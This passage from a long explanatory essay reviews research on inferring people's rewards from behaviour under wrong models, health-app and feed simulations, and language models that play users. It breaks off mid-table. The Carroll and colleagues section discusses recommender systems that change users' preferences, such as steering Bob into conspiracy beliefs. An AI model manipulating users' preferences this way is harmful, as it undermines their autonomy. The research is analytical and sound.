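In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A reward parameter θ near 0 means that she prefers low numbers, and a θ near 1 means that she prefers high ones. The modeller sees her pick 1, assumes noisy choice and infers that θ is near 1. In fact θ is near 0, but she is a billion times more likely to pick numbers extremely close to 1 than the model implies. If this range is a trillionth wide, she picks from it only about 6 times in 10,000. Her overall behaviour therefore hardly differs from what the model predicts, but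 the modeller happened to see one of these rare picks.

Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to affect exactly the actions that were observed. That seems right, since if the modeller watched her for longer, she would mostly pick low numbers, and those choices would correct the estimate of θ. The example is more of a warning about drawing conclusions from a few unusual actions than about slightly wrong models in general.

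### When the error stays in proportion

Their second result is more hopeful. Under two conditions,

$$\text{expected squared error in the reward} \;\le\; \frac{2}{m}\times\text{KL divergence}$$

Here the KL divergence is averaged over the situations the person encounters. The number m measures how sharply the fit worsens as the reward parameters move away from their best values.

With unlimited data, the proof assumes that the model's misfit is a bowl-shaped function of the reward parameters, with a curvature of at least m. The inferred reward minimises the misfit, which is never negative. At the true reward, the misfit equals the KL divergence. If the true reward is at distance e from the inferred one, its misfit is at least me²/2 above the minimum, so e² can't exceed 2/m times the KL divergence.

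The first condition is that exactly one reward function fits the person's behaviour best. Hong and colleagues admit that this is a strong assumption, which they make to keep the question of ambiguity separate. The assumption fails whenever the modeller allows arbitrary rewards, because potential-based shaping changes the rewards without changing behaviour.

The second condition, strong log-concavity, makes the misfit bowl-shaped. Roughly, if raising a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple counterexample in which going up in a small grid is the best move when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Actions that serve two purposes could easily behave this way. For example, someone might open her laptop if she strongly prefers either work or games, but go for a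 walk if she likes them about equally. Hong and colleagues require the condition of both the true behaviour and the assumed model. The argument with unlimited data needs it only for the assumed model, where the modeller can at least check it.

Even when both conditions hold, the bound may be too loose to be useful. If the modeller of the two-activity person assumes a β of 10 instead of 1 and considers values of δ from 0 to 0.05, the bound allows an error of up to 0.096, which is larger than the whole range. Hong and colleagues also derive a limit on the KL divergence caused by a wrong discount factor. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed γ of 0.95 and a true γ of 0.90, that limit is 40, whereas the mistake about β produces a divergence of 1.2. They conclude that improving the model will steadily improve the inferred reward, but strictly, only the upper limit on the error has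 to fall.

Their experiments are better evidence that errors stay moderate. In three 8-by-4 grids, simulated people could head for a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer spot worth 1, with a 30% chance of slipping in an unintended direction. Some underestimated the risk of slipping, and others were short-sighted. The researchers inferred the value of the goal as if neither bias existed, and small differences in behaviour led to small errors. They found the same in Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft, where they inferred the position of the landing pad from simulated pilots who misjudged their engines or hadn't finished training.

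They also recorded 10 people playing the game. These players tended to underestimate gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled flights and treated its behaviour as the true human behaviour. As they changed their assumed model in steps from a near-perfect pilot to the imitator, the estimate of the pad's position improved.

These tests were easy in two ways. Each had only one unknown number, which left little room for different rewards to explain the same behaviour. The researchers also improved their model of the 10 players by mixing in the right answer. A modeller without it might make the model better in one respect and worse in another.

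### Short-sightedness mistaken for noise

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, gave simulated people known biases and tried to infer their rewards. In 20 small random tasks, each with 64 possible reward functions, treating these people as noisy maximisers worked very badly, sometimes worse than making no inference at all.

Short-sightedness shows how this happens. In one of their grids, a person who plans only four steps ahead goes to a small reward nearby because she can't see a larger one further away. A modeller who assumes she is a noisy maximiser concludes that she values the small reward highly, since a noisy maximiser would go there only if the two rewards were close in value. Similarly, the simulated person with half an hour before dinner never starts a workout when γ is 0, even if finishing it is worth 50 to her. A modeller who sees her on the sofa and assumes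 a γ of 0.9 would infer that finishing is worth less than about 5.7.

Chan and colleagues found that knowing the type of bias was often enough to do much better than the noisy-choice assumption, even when the assumed strength of the bias was wrong. Modelling one form of short-sightedness as another, such as a fixed planning horizon as a low discount factor, also helped. A modeller with limited time should therefore probably find out what kind of mistakes people make before estimating β more precisely.

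A biased person can reveal more about her rewards than a perfect maximiser can, provided the modeller knows the bias. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so inference did barely better than a guess. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. For these drivers, inference typically gave the true reward function a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for a guess.

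The same is true of noise. If the reader were a perfect maximiser, her choice to keep reading would reveal only that δ is below 0.025. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves a related limit for people who are still learning. If the modeller knows only that these learners' average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, their behaviour reveals which action they prefer in each situation but nothing general about the rest of their preferences. Assuming noisy choice lets the modeller estimate the whole reward function, because how often a person fails to choose something then indicates how strongly she prefers it. An incorrect β can therefore distort that estimate badly.

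### Options the person never had

A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger one. Anyone who assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) uses this example to introduce mistaken assumptions about which options a person was choosing from.

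In the simulation, a person demonstrates a route through a grid containing lava, and a robot infers her rewards from the route. Regret is how much true reward the robot loses by being wrong about her options. The table shows three of the five kinds of error tested, each with 24 cases.

| Options the robot assumes | Mean regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Some of hers are missing and some are extra, but both lists include the best one | −0.001 | 1.2 |
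| All of hers, plus a better one that she lacks | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| Some of hers are missing and some are extra, including a better one that she lacks | 2.06 | 24.7 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so most mistakes about the person's options didn't change what the robot did. But a few mistakes, which don't show up in the averages, were disastrous. These happen when the person picks the best of several bad routes, but the robot assumes she could have taken any of several better ones. Her choice then looks like the worst one available, so the robot infers the opposite of what she wants, such as a preference for crossing lava and taking longer routes.

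Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a long list of assumed options. A long list is more likely to include something worse than what the person chose, which guards against inferring the exact opposite of what they want. It still doesn't prevent mistakes like the one about the peanuts. In a smart home, a resident who doesn't know she can change the thermostat may seem to enjoy the cold.

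### Which assumptions have to be right

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach much more pessimistic conclusions than Hong and colleagues, whose error measure they also criticise. That measure, the squared distance between two reward functions, can be tiny even if the functions are exact opposites, as long as all their values are small. Skalse and Abate's measure compares how two reward functions rank all possible policies, and is 0 when the rankings are the same and 1 when they are reversed.

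By this measure, they prove that no continuous model of behaviour, including noisy choice, guarantees an accurate reward if the person's policy differs even slightly from the model's. This is partly because someone who very slightly prefers reading to drawing behaves almost identically to someone with the opposite preference, so a tiny error can reverse the inferred preference. That would hardly matter to a nearly indifferent person, unless a system pursued the wrong preference at the expense of everything else.

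Skalse and Abate also prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can produce a distance of at least 0.5, and so can any error about what actions lead to. Potential-based shaping explains the result for the discount factor. If the reader loves new hobbies but soon tires of them, her true rewards might include the bonus of 95 for taking up drawing and the later losses of 5 an evening. With γ at 0.95, the bonus and losses cancel, so they don't affect her behaviour and can't be inferred from it. With γ at 0.96, they would add up to −25, a loss as large as her total reward from reading for ever. A modeller who assumed 0.96 would therefore never suspect that her rewards had this form.

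People may not have a single discount factor to estimate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites extensive research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, which means steeply over the near future and more gently after that.

A wrong β, however, is harmless in their framework, because it multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same number and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In the first example, a wrong β changed the prediction from 57% to 18% because the modeller had fixed c at 0.5, so only δ could adjust to compensate for the error. If c could vary too, a β of 10 with a c of 0.05 and a δ of 0 would also fit, and cutting that switch cost by the same 40% would again give 57%.

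The discount factor has the opposite effect. If the modeller assumes a γ of 0.96 and a β of 10, the inferred δ falls from 0.0225 to 0.018, but the total advantage of drawing is still 0.45, so the prediction for the cheaper switch is still 18%.

| Wrong assumption | All rewards unknown | Only δ unknown |
|---|---|---|
| β | Same ranking of policies | Prediction changes from 57% to 18% |
| γ | Ranking can be badly wrong | Prediction stays at 18% |

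The accuracy needed in the model of the person therefore depends on which rewards the modeller considers possible and what the system will change. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but the true reward must then be among those that remain.

### Grounds for optimism and pessimism

Earlier research showed that observing a person in two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity in their rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which a program chooses the environments, and it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. The paper also proves that the loss from a wrong β grows with the square of the relative error, so a 10% error contributes a factor of 0.01 and a 20% error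 a factor of 0.04.

This guarantee doesn't cover large mistakes, such as assuming β is 10 when it is 1. It also requires that a single reward function, close to the true one, explains the person's behaviour in every environment. The parents in Haifa would not meet that requirement if the fine removed their guilt. Villin and colleagues also note that no amount of extra data removes the error that a wrong model causes.

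*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) also finds that errors shrink gradually. When a program is unsure what situation a person was in, the resulting bias in the inferred reward falls with the square root of the error in the program's beliefs about that situation, so halving the bias requires cutting that error to a quarter. This result assumes the model of how people choose is correct.

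In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that actions alone can't always reveal whether a user is biased. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, but a user overlooks one success in five. However long anyone watches, she behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option succeeds 40% of the time. The proof assumes that the observer doesn't see the successes, so a designer who can measure them, as a smart home measures temperature, has a better chance of detecting the bias.

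A system can help detect confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, by making a user's favoured option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user abandons the option, while a biased user who is confident enough keeps choosing it. But this test means deliberately worsening the user's results, and Biechy and colleagues show that it gives no information about a user who merely overlooks successes.

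Some researchers try to rely less on a fixed model of choice. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, ask a language model how likely each human judgement is to reflect a cognitive bias, and lower β, the assumed rationality of the judgement, when bias is likely. Even when three quarters of the training judgements were biased, models trained this way preferred unbiased answers more often than models trained with a fixed β. The test questions had right answers, though, so these results don't show whether the method works for questions that have none, such as whether someone should enjoy drawing.

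*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a program to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples where the rewards are already known. The program scored close to the maximum on an existing test with biased behaviour. The method relies on people behaving the same way when the program is used as they did in its training examples, which is doubtful when a new AI system may change how they behave.

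Researchers can also change the people instead of the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments in which teaching participants a particular model of preferences made their stated preferences fit it better. This may help with collecting training data, but it can't improve forecasts about users who haven't been taught the model.

For predicting how users will respond to a new system, the pessimistic view of reward inference has the better case so far. On this view, a good fit to past behaviour is weak evidence about people's rewards, because very different rewards fit equally well and a new system may make those differences matter. The optimistic view is that better models of people give better estimates, as in most measurement, and that the disastrous cases are contrived. However, the reassuring experiments tested how well researchers recovered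 a single unknown number, not how well they predicted people's behaviour in changed conditions.

An experiment with known payments could test both readings. Researchers would pay people for two activities, use several models to infer the payments from their choices, and then make it easier to switch between the activities. The results would support the optimists if the models that best fitted the first choices also inferred the payments most accurately and best predicted the new choices. They would support the pessimists if models that fitted equally well made very different predictions, as those with β at 1 and 10 do, or if the inferred payments changed when only the difficulty of switching had changed.

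## A health app and a social media feed planned around simulated users

A wrong model of a person does the most harm when a system uses it to decide how to treat that person. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) presents a health app that uses a model of its user to choose its actions. The app is meant for tasks that take effort now and bring benefits much later, such as physical therapy, taking medication on schedule or passing an online course.

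The simulated user plans perfectly, but her rewards or discount factor keep her from reaching her own goal. She wants a healthy shoulder, but the exercises are unpleasant today and recovery is months away. With a low discount factor γ, skipping the exercises is her best policy. The app tries to change her rewards or discount factor.

### A chain of steps towards a goal

In the model, a person's progress is a position on a chain that ends at the goal. At each step she either exercises or doesn't. Exercising has a burden and usually moves her one place closer to the goal. If she doesn't exercise, she may slip back or give up for good. Eleven numbers describe each person, including the burden, the reward for reaching the goal, the discount factor and how strongly she responds to help.

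Suppose that exercising always brings progress and that not exercising is worth 0. With a burden of b and a goal reward of G, exercising all the way from k steps away is worth

$$\gamma^k G - b\,\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

The first part is the discounted reward for reaching the goal, and the second is the total discounted burden on the way. She exercises whenever the result is positive, so she carries on by herself when she is within a threshold distance of the goal.

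At each step the app can do nothing, raise her discount factor γ to make her more patient, or reduce the burden. To raise γ, it might guide her through imagining a future event as if it were happening now. To reduce the burden, it might offer a badge, an encouraging message or cash. In the experiments, an intervention lasts one step and either adds 0.3 to γ or subtracts 0.4 from the burden.

Nofshin and colleagues show the best plan for two very short-sighted people, both with γ at 0.1, whose burdens are 0.3 and 2. Setting G to 10 in the formula reproduces their pattern:

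| Steps from the goal | Burden of 0.3 | Burden of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 4 | Reduce the burden | No help works |
| 3 or 2 | Either kind of help | No help works |
| 1 | She needs no help | Raise γ |

For the person with the lower burden, the badge outweighs the effort, so she exercises however far she is from the goal. For the person with the higher burden, the badge still leaves a burden of 1.6. One step from the goal, finishing is worth only 0.1 × 10 = 1 to her, so the badge doesn't get her to exercise. Raising γ to 0.4 makes finishing worth 4, which is more than the full burden of 2. But the app could help her only at that step, and she will never reach it if she starts at the beginning of the chain.

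An error in the assumed burden equal to 1% of the reward for finishing can change the plan completely. With γ at 0.1 and a finishing reward G of 10, a person with a burden of 0.35 will exercise from any distance if she gets a badge. If her burden is 0.45, neither kind of help works until she is two steps from the goal.

Nofshin and colleagues prove that the best plan for anyone on a chain has up to three zones. The app does nothing when the person is far from the goal, helps when she is closer, and leaves her alone when she is close enough to need no help. The app may withhold help even when it would work, if helping her all the way to the goal would not be worth it. The researchers describe this as waiting until the person is closer to the goal. But in their model she gets closer only by exercising, so waiting means never helping her.

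### The right help from a wrong model

The app can use an inaccurate model of a person and still help her in the right way. Nofshin and colleagues therefore treat two models of a person as equivalent if they lead to the same best plan for the app, even if their predictions about her differ.

Nofshin (2024) points out in *Leveraging Interpretable Human Models to Personalize AI interventions for Behavior Change* that a short-sighted person and a person who sees little reward in the goal will both avoid working towards it. The short-sighted person with a burden of 0.3 exercises unaided only when one step remains, and so does a more patient person, with γ at 0.4, for whom finishing is worth only 2. Raising γ by 0.3 gets both to exercise from three steps away, and a badge gets both to exercise from any distance, so the app could confuse them without doing any harm.

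The difference would matter if the designers added a new kind of help, such as a prize that doubled the reward for finishing. When both people are two steps from the goal, the prize would persuade the patient person to exercise but not the short-sighted one. So a model that is good enough for choosing between two kinds of help may be inadequate once a third is added.

Some more complicated simulated users are also equivalent to one on a chain. For example, if both kinds of help backfire, the best plan is to leave the user alone, as it would be if neither kind had any effect.

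### When the person doesn't fit the chain

Nofshin and colleagues tested the app on simulated people with randomly drawn parameters, which the app had to estimate from their behaviour. The app lost 50 points if the person gave up, 1 point for each step on which it intervened and 0.5 for most other steps, so scores closer to zero were better. The researchers counted only people whom a perfectly informed app could get to the goal, which made comparisons clearer but left out those the app could never help.

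When people did follow the chain model, the app learned to help them faster than any of five alternatives, which included always giving the same help and general learning methods that assume nothing about the person's rewards. One of the general methods needed at least 100 attempts at the task before it beat random help, and few people would put up with an app for that long.

The researchers then made the simulated people differ from the model in 12 ways, one at a time, first slightly and then greatly. The table gives average scores on the sixth attempt for five of these differences.

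| How the person differs from the model | Chain model, small difference | Best alternative, small difference | Chain model, large difference | Best alternative, large difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward varies from step to step | −5.5 | −14.8 | −6.9 | −14.7 |
| Discount factor varies | −7.8 | −15.8 | −20.7 | −21.2 |
| Choices are noisy | −7.2 | −16.0 | −24.3 | −23.4 |
| Burden varies | −14.5 | −14.4 | −36.0 | −33.4 |
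| App misjudges distance to the goal | −21.2 | −15.6 | −35.8 | −24.5 |

Going by the published averages, the chain model did best in ten of the twelve tests with small differences, though Nofshin and colleagues count nine. With large differences, it did best in seven. Most of its losses were small enough to be due to chance. The clear failure came when the app badly misjudged how far the person was from the goal.

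Even the perfectly informed app did poorly when the burden varied, and the researchers conclude that modelling the burden well is particularly important. That may be true, but the tests also changed the burden by a much larger proportion than the goal reward. In the tests with small differences, each reward varied by up to 0.5 either way, which was at most 10% of a typical goal reward of between 5 and 15. A typical burden was between 0.2 and 1, so the same variation could more than triple it or make exercising pleasant.

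The noisiest simulated users in these tests had a β of 5, and at that level the app had already lost its advantage. Real people may be noisier, and they will differ from the model in several ways at once, which the tests didn't cover. The tests also didn't include people who learn during the task or who start to ignore the app's messages as they get used to them.

No one used the app in any of these experiments. Nofshin describes plans to test the approach on real users with a flashcard app, measuring whether they complete their target number of study sessions each week.

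### A feed and three groups of users

A feed that recommends content poses the opposite problem, because its users may do too much of something they enjoy. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulate users whose behaviour is part habit and part planning. The habitual part uses Q-learning, while the planning part learns what each action leads to and looks ahead. A weight w, between 0 and 1, combines the two:

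$$Q = w\,Q_{\text{planning}} + (1-w)\,Q_{\text{habit}}$$

Suppose a user values opening the feed at 3 by habit but at −2 after planning, which accounts for how she will feel later, and values a walk at 1 either way. If w is the weight on planning, the feed is worth 3 − 5w, so she opens it if w is below 0.4 and goes for a walk if w is above 0.4. (Livella and colleagues call this weight β, but it is unrelated to the β in noisy choice.)

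The simulated users can do something good for their well-being, wait, or use the feed. A short session may end with little penalty or turn into a long one, which has bad after-effects. The three simulated populations differ in how rewarding the content is. Users in the first find most of it highly addictive, users in the second find most of it non-addictive, and for users in the third it is mixed.

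An engagement-maximising feed gains 1 when a user accepts a recommendation and loses 1 when the user rejects it. Most of the first population ended up using this feed compulsively, while the second gradually left it for healthier activities. Few users settled into moderate use. As with the smart home, the same system had opposite effects on users with different rewards. A company that simulated only the second population might therefore never notice the risk of compulsive use.

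The alternative feed adds a module that gains 1 when a user avoids content and loses 1 when a session goes on too long. This reduced compulsive use and made moderate use more common, but over time many users stopped using the feed altogether. The results were more stable when the engagement module learned more slowly, which gave the other module time to learn to discourage long sessions. The final version, in which both modules learn from every interaction, produced the most stable moderate use and substantially reduced compulsive use across the populations. It still worked when the feed had 16 kinds of content instead of four.

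These claims come from a three-page extended abstract that reports 200 simulations per type of user but gives no percentages, so readers can't tell whether compulsive use fell by a tenth or almost disappeared. Livella and colleagues refer readers to a GitHub repository for their code and further results. The feed they used for comparison was also deliberately aggressive, with two modules both maximising engagement, so an ordinary feed might have done better in the comparison.

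Even with full figures, the simulation couldn't show that the alternative feed would be good for people. The researchers decided that long sessions are harmful and rewarded one module for preventing them, so fewer long sessions were to be expected. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on the assumed penalties. In the abstract, "addicted" means that a simulated user chooses short-term rewards too often, judged by the assumed rewards, and is not a clinical diagnosis. The researchers also acknowledge that compulsive use persisted under difficult conditions.

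Some human evidence supports combining habit with reward learning. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* reports that a mixture of the two explains the posting behaviour of 2,696 Twitter users, including those in a preregistered replication. But posting differs from scrolling, and posting data can't show how much people suffer after a long session.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment on a real platform. A campaign meant to promote social good made the platform more engaging, even after the campaign ended. The evidence suggests that the recommender learned from people's reactions to the campaign and changed what it showed them. A module that discourages long sessions would also change the behaviour that the rest of the feed learns from, so its designers would need to follow users for a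 long time.

### When the system changes the rewards

Both simulations leave out lasting changes in what people want. In the health app, the effect of each intervention disappears after one step. Livella and colleagues do not describe any way for the feed to change how much a user enjoys a given kind of content. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when a system can change the rewards it is supposed to serve in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

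They extend the Markov decision process by adding θ, which stands for everything about the person that affects how she evaluates actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. Each θ has its own reward function, R with subscript θ. The system's action a can change both the situation s and the person:

$$\mathcal{T}(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$$

This is the probability that the next situation is s′ and the person's next state is θ′. Carroll and colleagues call the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process. Each reward function covers all the system's actions, including those it takes when the person is in a different state, so she can disapprove now of something she will approve of later.

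In one example, Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired.

| | Do nothing | Nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Reward according to tired Diana | 10 | −100 |
| Reward according to energised Diana | −100 | 100 |

Suppose a modeller measures Diana's rewards perfectly while she is tired and assumes they won't change. The model predicts that three nudges will be worth −300 to her. But the first nudge energises her and changes her rewards, so she rates the nudges −100, 100 and 100 as she receives them, for a total of 100.

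If the modeller knew how nudges affect Diana, the simulation could include θ and predict her ratings correctly. In practice this would be difficult, because the modeller would have to learn every reward function she might come to have and what would move her from one to another. Even then, it would be unclear what the trainer should do, because no plan is best according to both tired Diana and energised Diana. Over three steps, doing nothing is worth 30 according to tired Diana and −300 according to energised Diana, while nudging is worth −300 according to tired Diana and 300 according to energised Diana.

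### Whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's reward functions a system should serve. Here is what each one recommends for Diana over three steps if she starts out tired:

| Rule | What the trainer does |
|---|---|
| Use her reward function at each moment | Nudges every time |
| Use her reward function at the end | Nudges every time |
| Use her reward function at the start | Nothing |
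| Consider only the next step | Nothing |
| Use the reward functions she would have had without the system | Nothing |
| Use her reward function at each moment, but never influence it | Nothing |
| Use one reward function that the designer chooses | Depends on the choice |
| Act only if no reward function rates the result worse than inaction | Nothing |

Many people would probably side with energised Diana. Carroll and colleagues give another example with exactly the same numbers, in which a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob objects at first, but wants to see more once he believes them. The two rules that lead the app to make Diana energised would also lead this system to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. No rule that uses only the numbers can treat the two cases differently, so someone has to judge which kind of influence is acceptable.

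How far ahead the system plans also matters. Under the first rule, doing nothing for two steps is worth 20 and nudging is worth 0, so the trainer leaves Diana alone. Over three steps, doing nothing is worth 30 and nudging is worth 100, so it nudges her. Planning only for the short term isn't always better, though. A news feed that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, because users lose trust in it only later.

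A system that serves the preferences a person started with has no direct reason to change them, but it also ignores any later change in what the person wants. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system first measures his preferences, it will keep showing them to him even if he later loses interest. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but will hate the life once he has it. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he becomes.

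The last rule in the table is the researchers' own proposal. Among the plans that pass this test, it chooses one that no other passing plan can beat under some reward functions without doing worse under others. This protects people from influence that any version of themselves would reject, but it leaves Diana no better off than if the system didn't exist. Designers must therefore either build a cautious system that often does nothing, or decide which influence is good for people and risk being wrong. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people often manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. Their examples prove that each rule can fail, but they don't measure how often it would fail with real users.

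Nofshin and colleagues say that their app should be used only by people who already have a long-term goal, and that it must not change that goal. This gives a person's stated goal priority over her present reluctance, which seems reasonable for someone who has signed up for physical therapy. But if she stops because the exercises are making her shoulder worse, a model that explains her behaviour by short-sightedness will represent her good reason as a defect to correct.

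Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that designers should govern how AI systems change people's preferences, instead of treating those preferences as a fixed target. They want the changes to be coherent, free of manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection. Someone would still have to decide what counts as manipulation, so the proposal doesn't remove the difficulty that Diana and Bob illustrate.

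Kanwal and Tran review psychological research finding that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. This also affects predictions near a threshold. Someone almost indifferent between reading and drawing might take up drawing because an app suggested it, and then come to prefer it. Her later behaviour would seem to confirm a modeller's assumption that she had liked drawing slightly better from the start, even if that assumption was wrong.

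## Language models playing the user

A designer can read and change the rewards of the simulated users in the health app and the feed, but a language model that plays the user from a written brief has no explicit reward values to inspect. It still behaves as though it preferred some things to others, and the source of those apparent preferences affects how it responds when an incentive changes.

### Where the wants come from

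The language model reads its brief and writes a message as the customer. The agent under test replies, and the model writes the next message based on the conversation so far. The exchange continues until the model produces a marker that ends it or it reaches a limit.

Suppose a language model is playing a customer who wants a refund for a kettle and is in a hurry. If the brief doesn't specify how long she will argue or whether she would accept a voucher, the model fills these gaps with behaviour it learned in training. Companies train most language models to be helpful assistants, so the simulated customer is likely to be unusually helpful too.

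Some developers train the model further for the role. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, first trained a model to predict what real users had written to chatbots. They then used reinforcement learning, with this reward for each conversation:

$$r = q\,(c + n + t)$$

Here q is 1 if the conversation passes basic checks, such as not copying the brief word for word, and 0 if it fails. The term c is the share of the brief's requirements that the simulated user conveys. The term n is 1 if a detector program classifies the messages as a real person's, and 0 otherwise. The last term, t, is 0.2 if the simulated user ends the conversation after conveying all the requirements, −0.2 if it ends the conversation too early, and 0 if it never ends it.

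This training reward is a reward assumption in the sense that modellers chose its terms and weights and an algorithm maximises it. But it measures how well the model imitates a customer rather than how well the customer gets what she wants. For example, it depends on whether a detector takes the model for a person, which doesn't matter to a real customer.

The goal and persona in the brief are only analogous to a reward assumption. They describe what the customer wants, but not how much she wants it compared with everything else. Even if the brief lists payoffs in numbers, the model receives them as text and nothing forces it to maximise them. The model's own tendencies are an even looser analogy, because nobody chose them to describe this customer.

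### Simulated customers and real ones

The choice of model to play the user can affect results as much as the brief it is given. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested one agent, GPT-4o, on the 115 retail tasks of τ-bench and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent completed 67.0% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who updated the customer model could mistake the higher completion rate for an improvement in the agent.

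The researchers then asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks, which had been graded for difficulty by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. For the American participants, the agent's success rate differed from the simulated one by 15.1 percentage points on average across the difficulty levels. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five simulated runs, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five.

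Chance probably explains part of the gap on the hardest tasks. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so more simulated runs would probably have produced some successes too.

A single simulated customer is a better stand-in for some groups of speakers than for others, and these differences are less likely to be due to chance. The average error was 11.7 points for White speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also completed fewer of the second group's tasks (39.4% compared with 50.6%). Among participants aged 18 to 34, the error was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians and 18.9 for Indians.

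In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 retail and airline tasks. They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched people, combining four aspects of conversation with the agent's success rate and user ratings. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

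The simulated customers were too cooperative. Of GPT-4o's messages, 49% were polite and only 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages. Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once and to try another approach where a person might complain. Most of the general-purpose models inflated the agent's success rate, which was 63.6% with people and as high as 77.8% with simulated customers.

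Language models playing the user also rated the agent too positively. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were higher than people's by 18% of the scale, although it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. Developers can't learn much about when customers will lose patience and leave from simulated users that seldom get annoyed.

Telling a model to behave more like a person may not be enough. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona for GPT-5-mini based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

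### Whether to trust an AI's answer

A simulated user can be wrong about how often people do something and still be right about what makes them do it more. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) tests models on both. It uses published results from an experiment in which 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to use the answer or look it up themselves. The answers covered five subjects and began with strong, moderate or weak expressions of certainty, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure it's". The paper compares the models with people on how often they used the answer in each of the 15 combinations of subject and certainty.

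Here is how two of the models responded to a change in wording or subject, in percentage points:

| Increase in reliance on the AI | People | Mistral Small | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong instead of weak certainty, average of five subjects | 77 | 32 | 35 |
| Mathematics instead of law, strong certainty | 7 | 10 | 53 |

Both models reacted too little to the AI's certainty, and Qwen 72B reacted far too much to the subject. Changing the AI's certainty or the subject affects how likely the user thinks relying on the AI is to produce a right answer, but not what a right answer is worth.

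Mistral Small came closest to people in a version of the test where models chose between two lettered options, but its rates were still off by 22.5 points on average. Its predictions of the differences between subjects were off by an average of 8.3 points. Predicting no difference at all would have given an error of 4.6 points, and Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the experiment with new people would give an error of about 3.5 points.

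A smaller model, Mistral 7B, reacted in the wrong direction. In a separate test, five differences between subjects were clear for both the model and people, and the model got all five backwards.

Adding varied personas to Phi-3.5, another small model, reduced the average error in its rates from 37.8 to 20.0 points but raised its error on differences between subjects from 10.3 to 17.2. A prompt can therefore make a simulated user's average behaviour more human while making its response to change less human. Wang and Hu tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so the leading models might do better.

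### Reacting to a change of units

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number only changes the units, so a player who perfectly maximises their payoff would play the same way. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested whether this holds for five commercial models in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets no penalty and the other player gets a penalty of 10.

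The models played 10,000 games of ten rounds in five languages, with the penalties multiplied by numbers from 0.01 to 1,000. The prompt told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each model's cooperation rate varied with the scale of the penalties, and how much more it cooperated when told it was cooperative rather than selfish. "Tiny" means no penalty was above 1.

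| Model | Highest minus lowest cooperation rate | Effect of cooperative persona, tiny penalties | Effect of cooperative persona, larger penalties |
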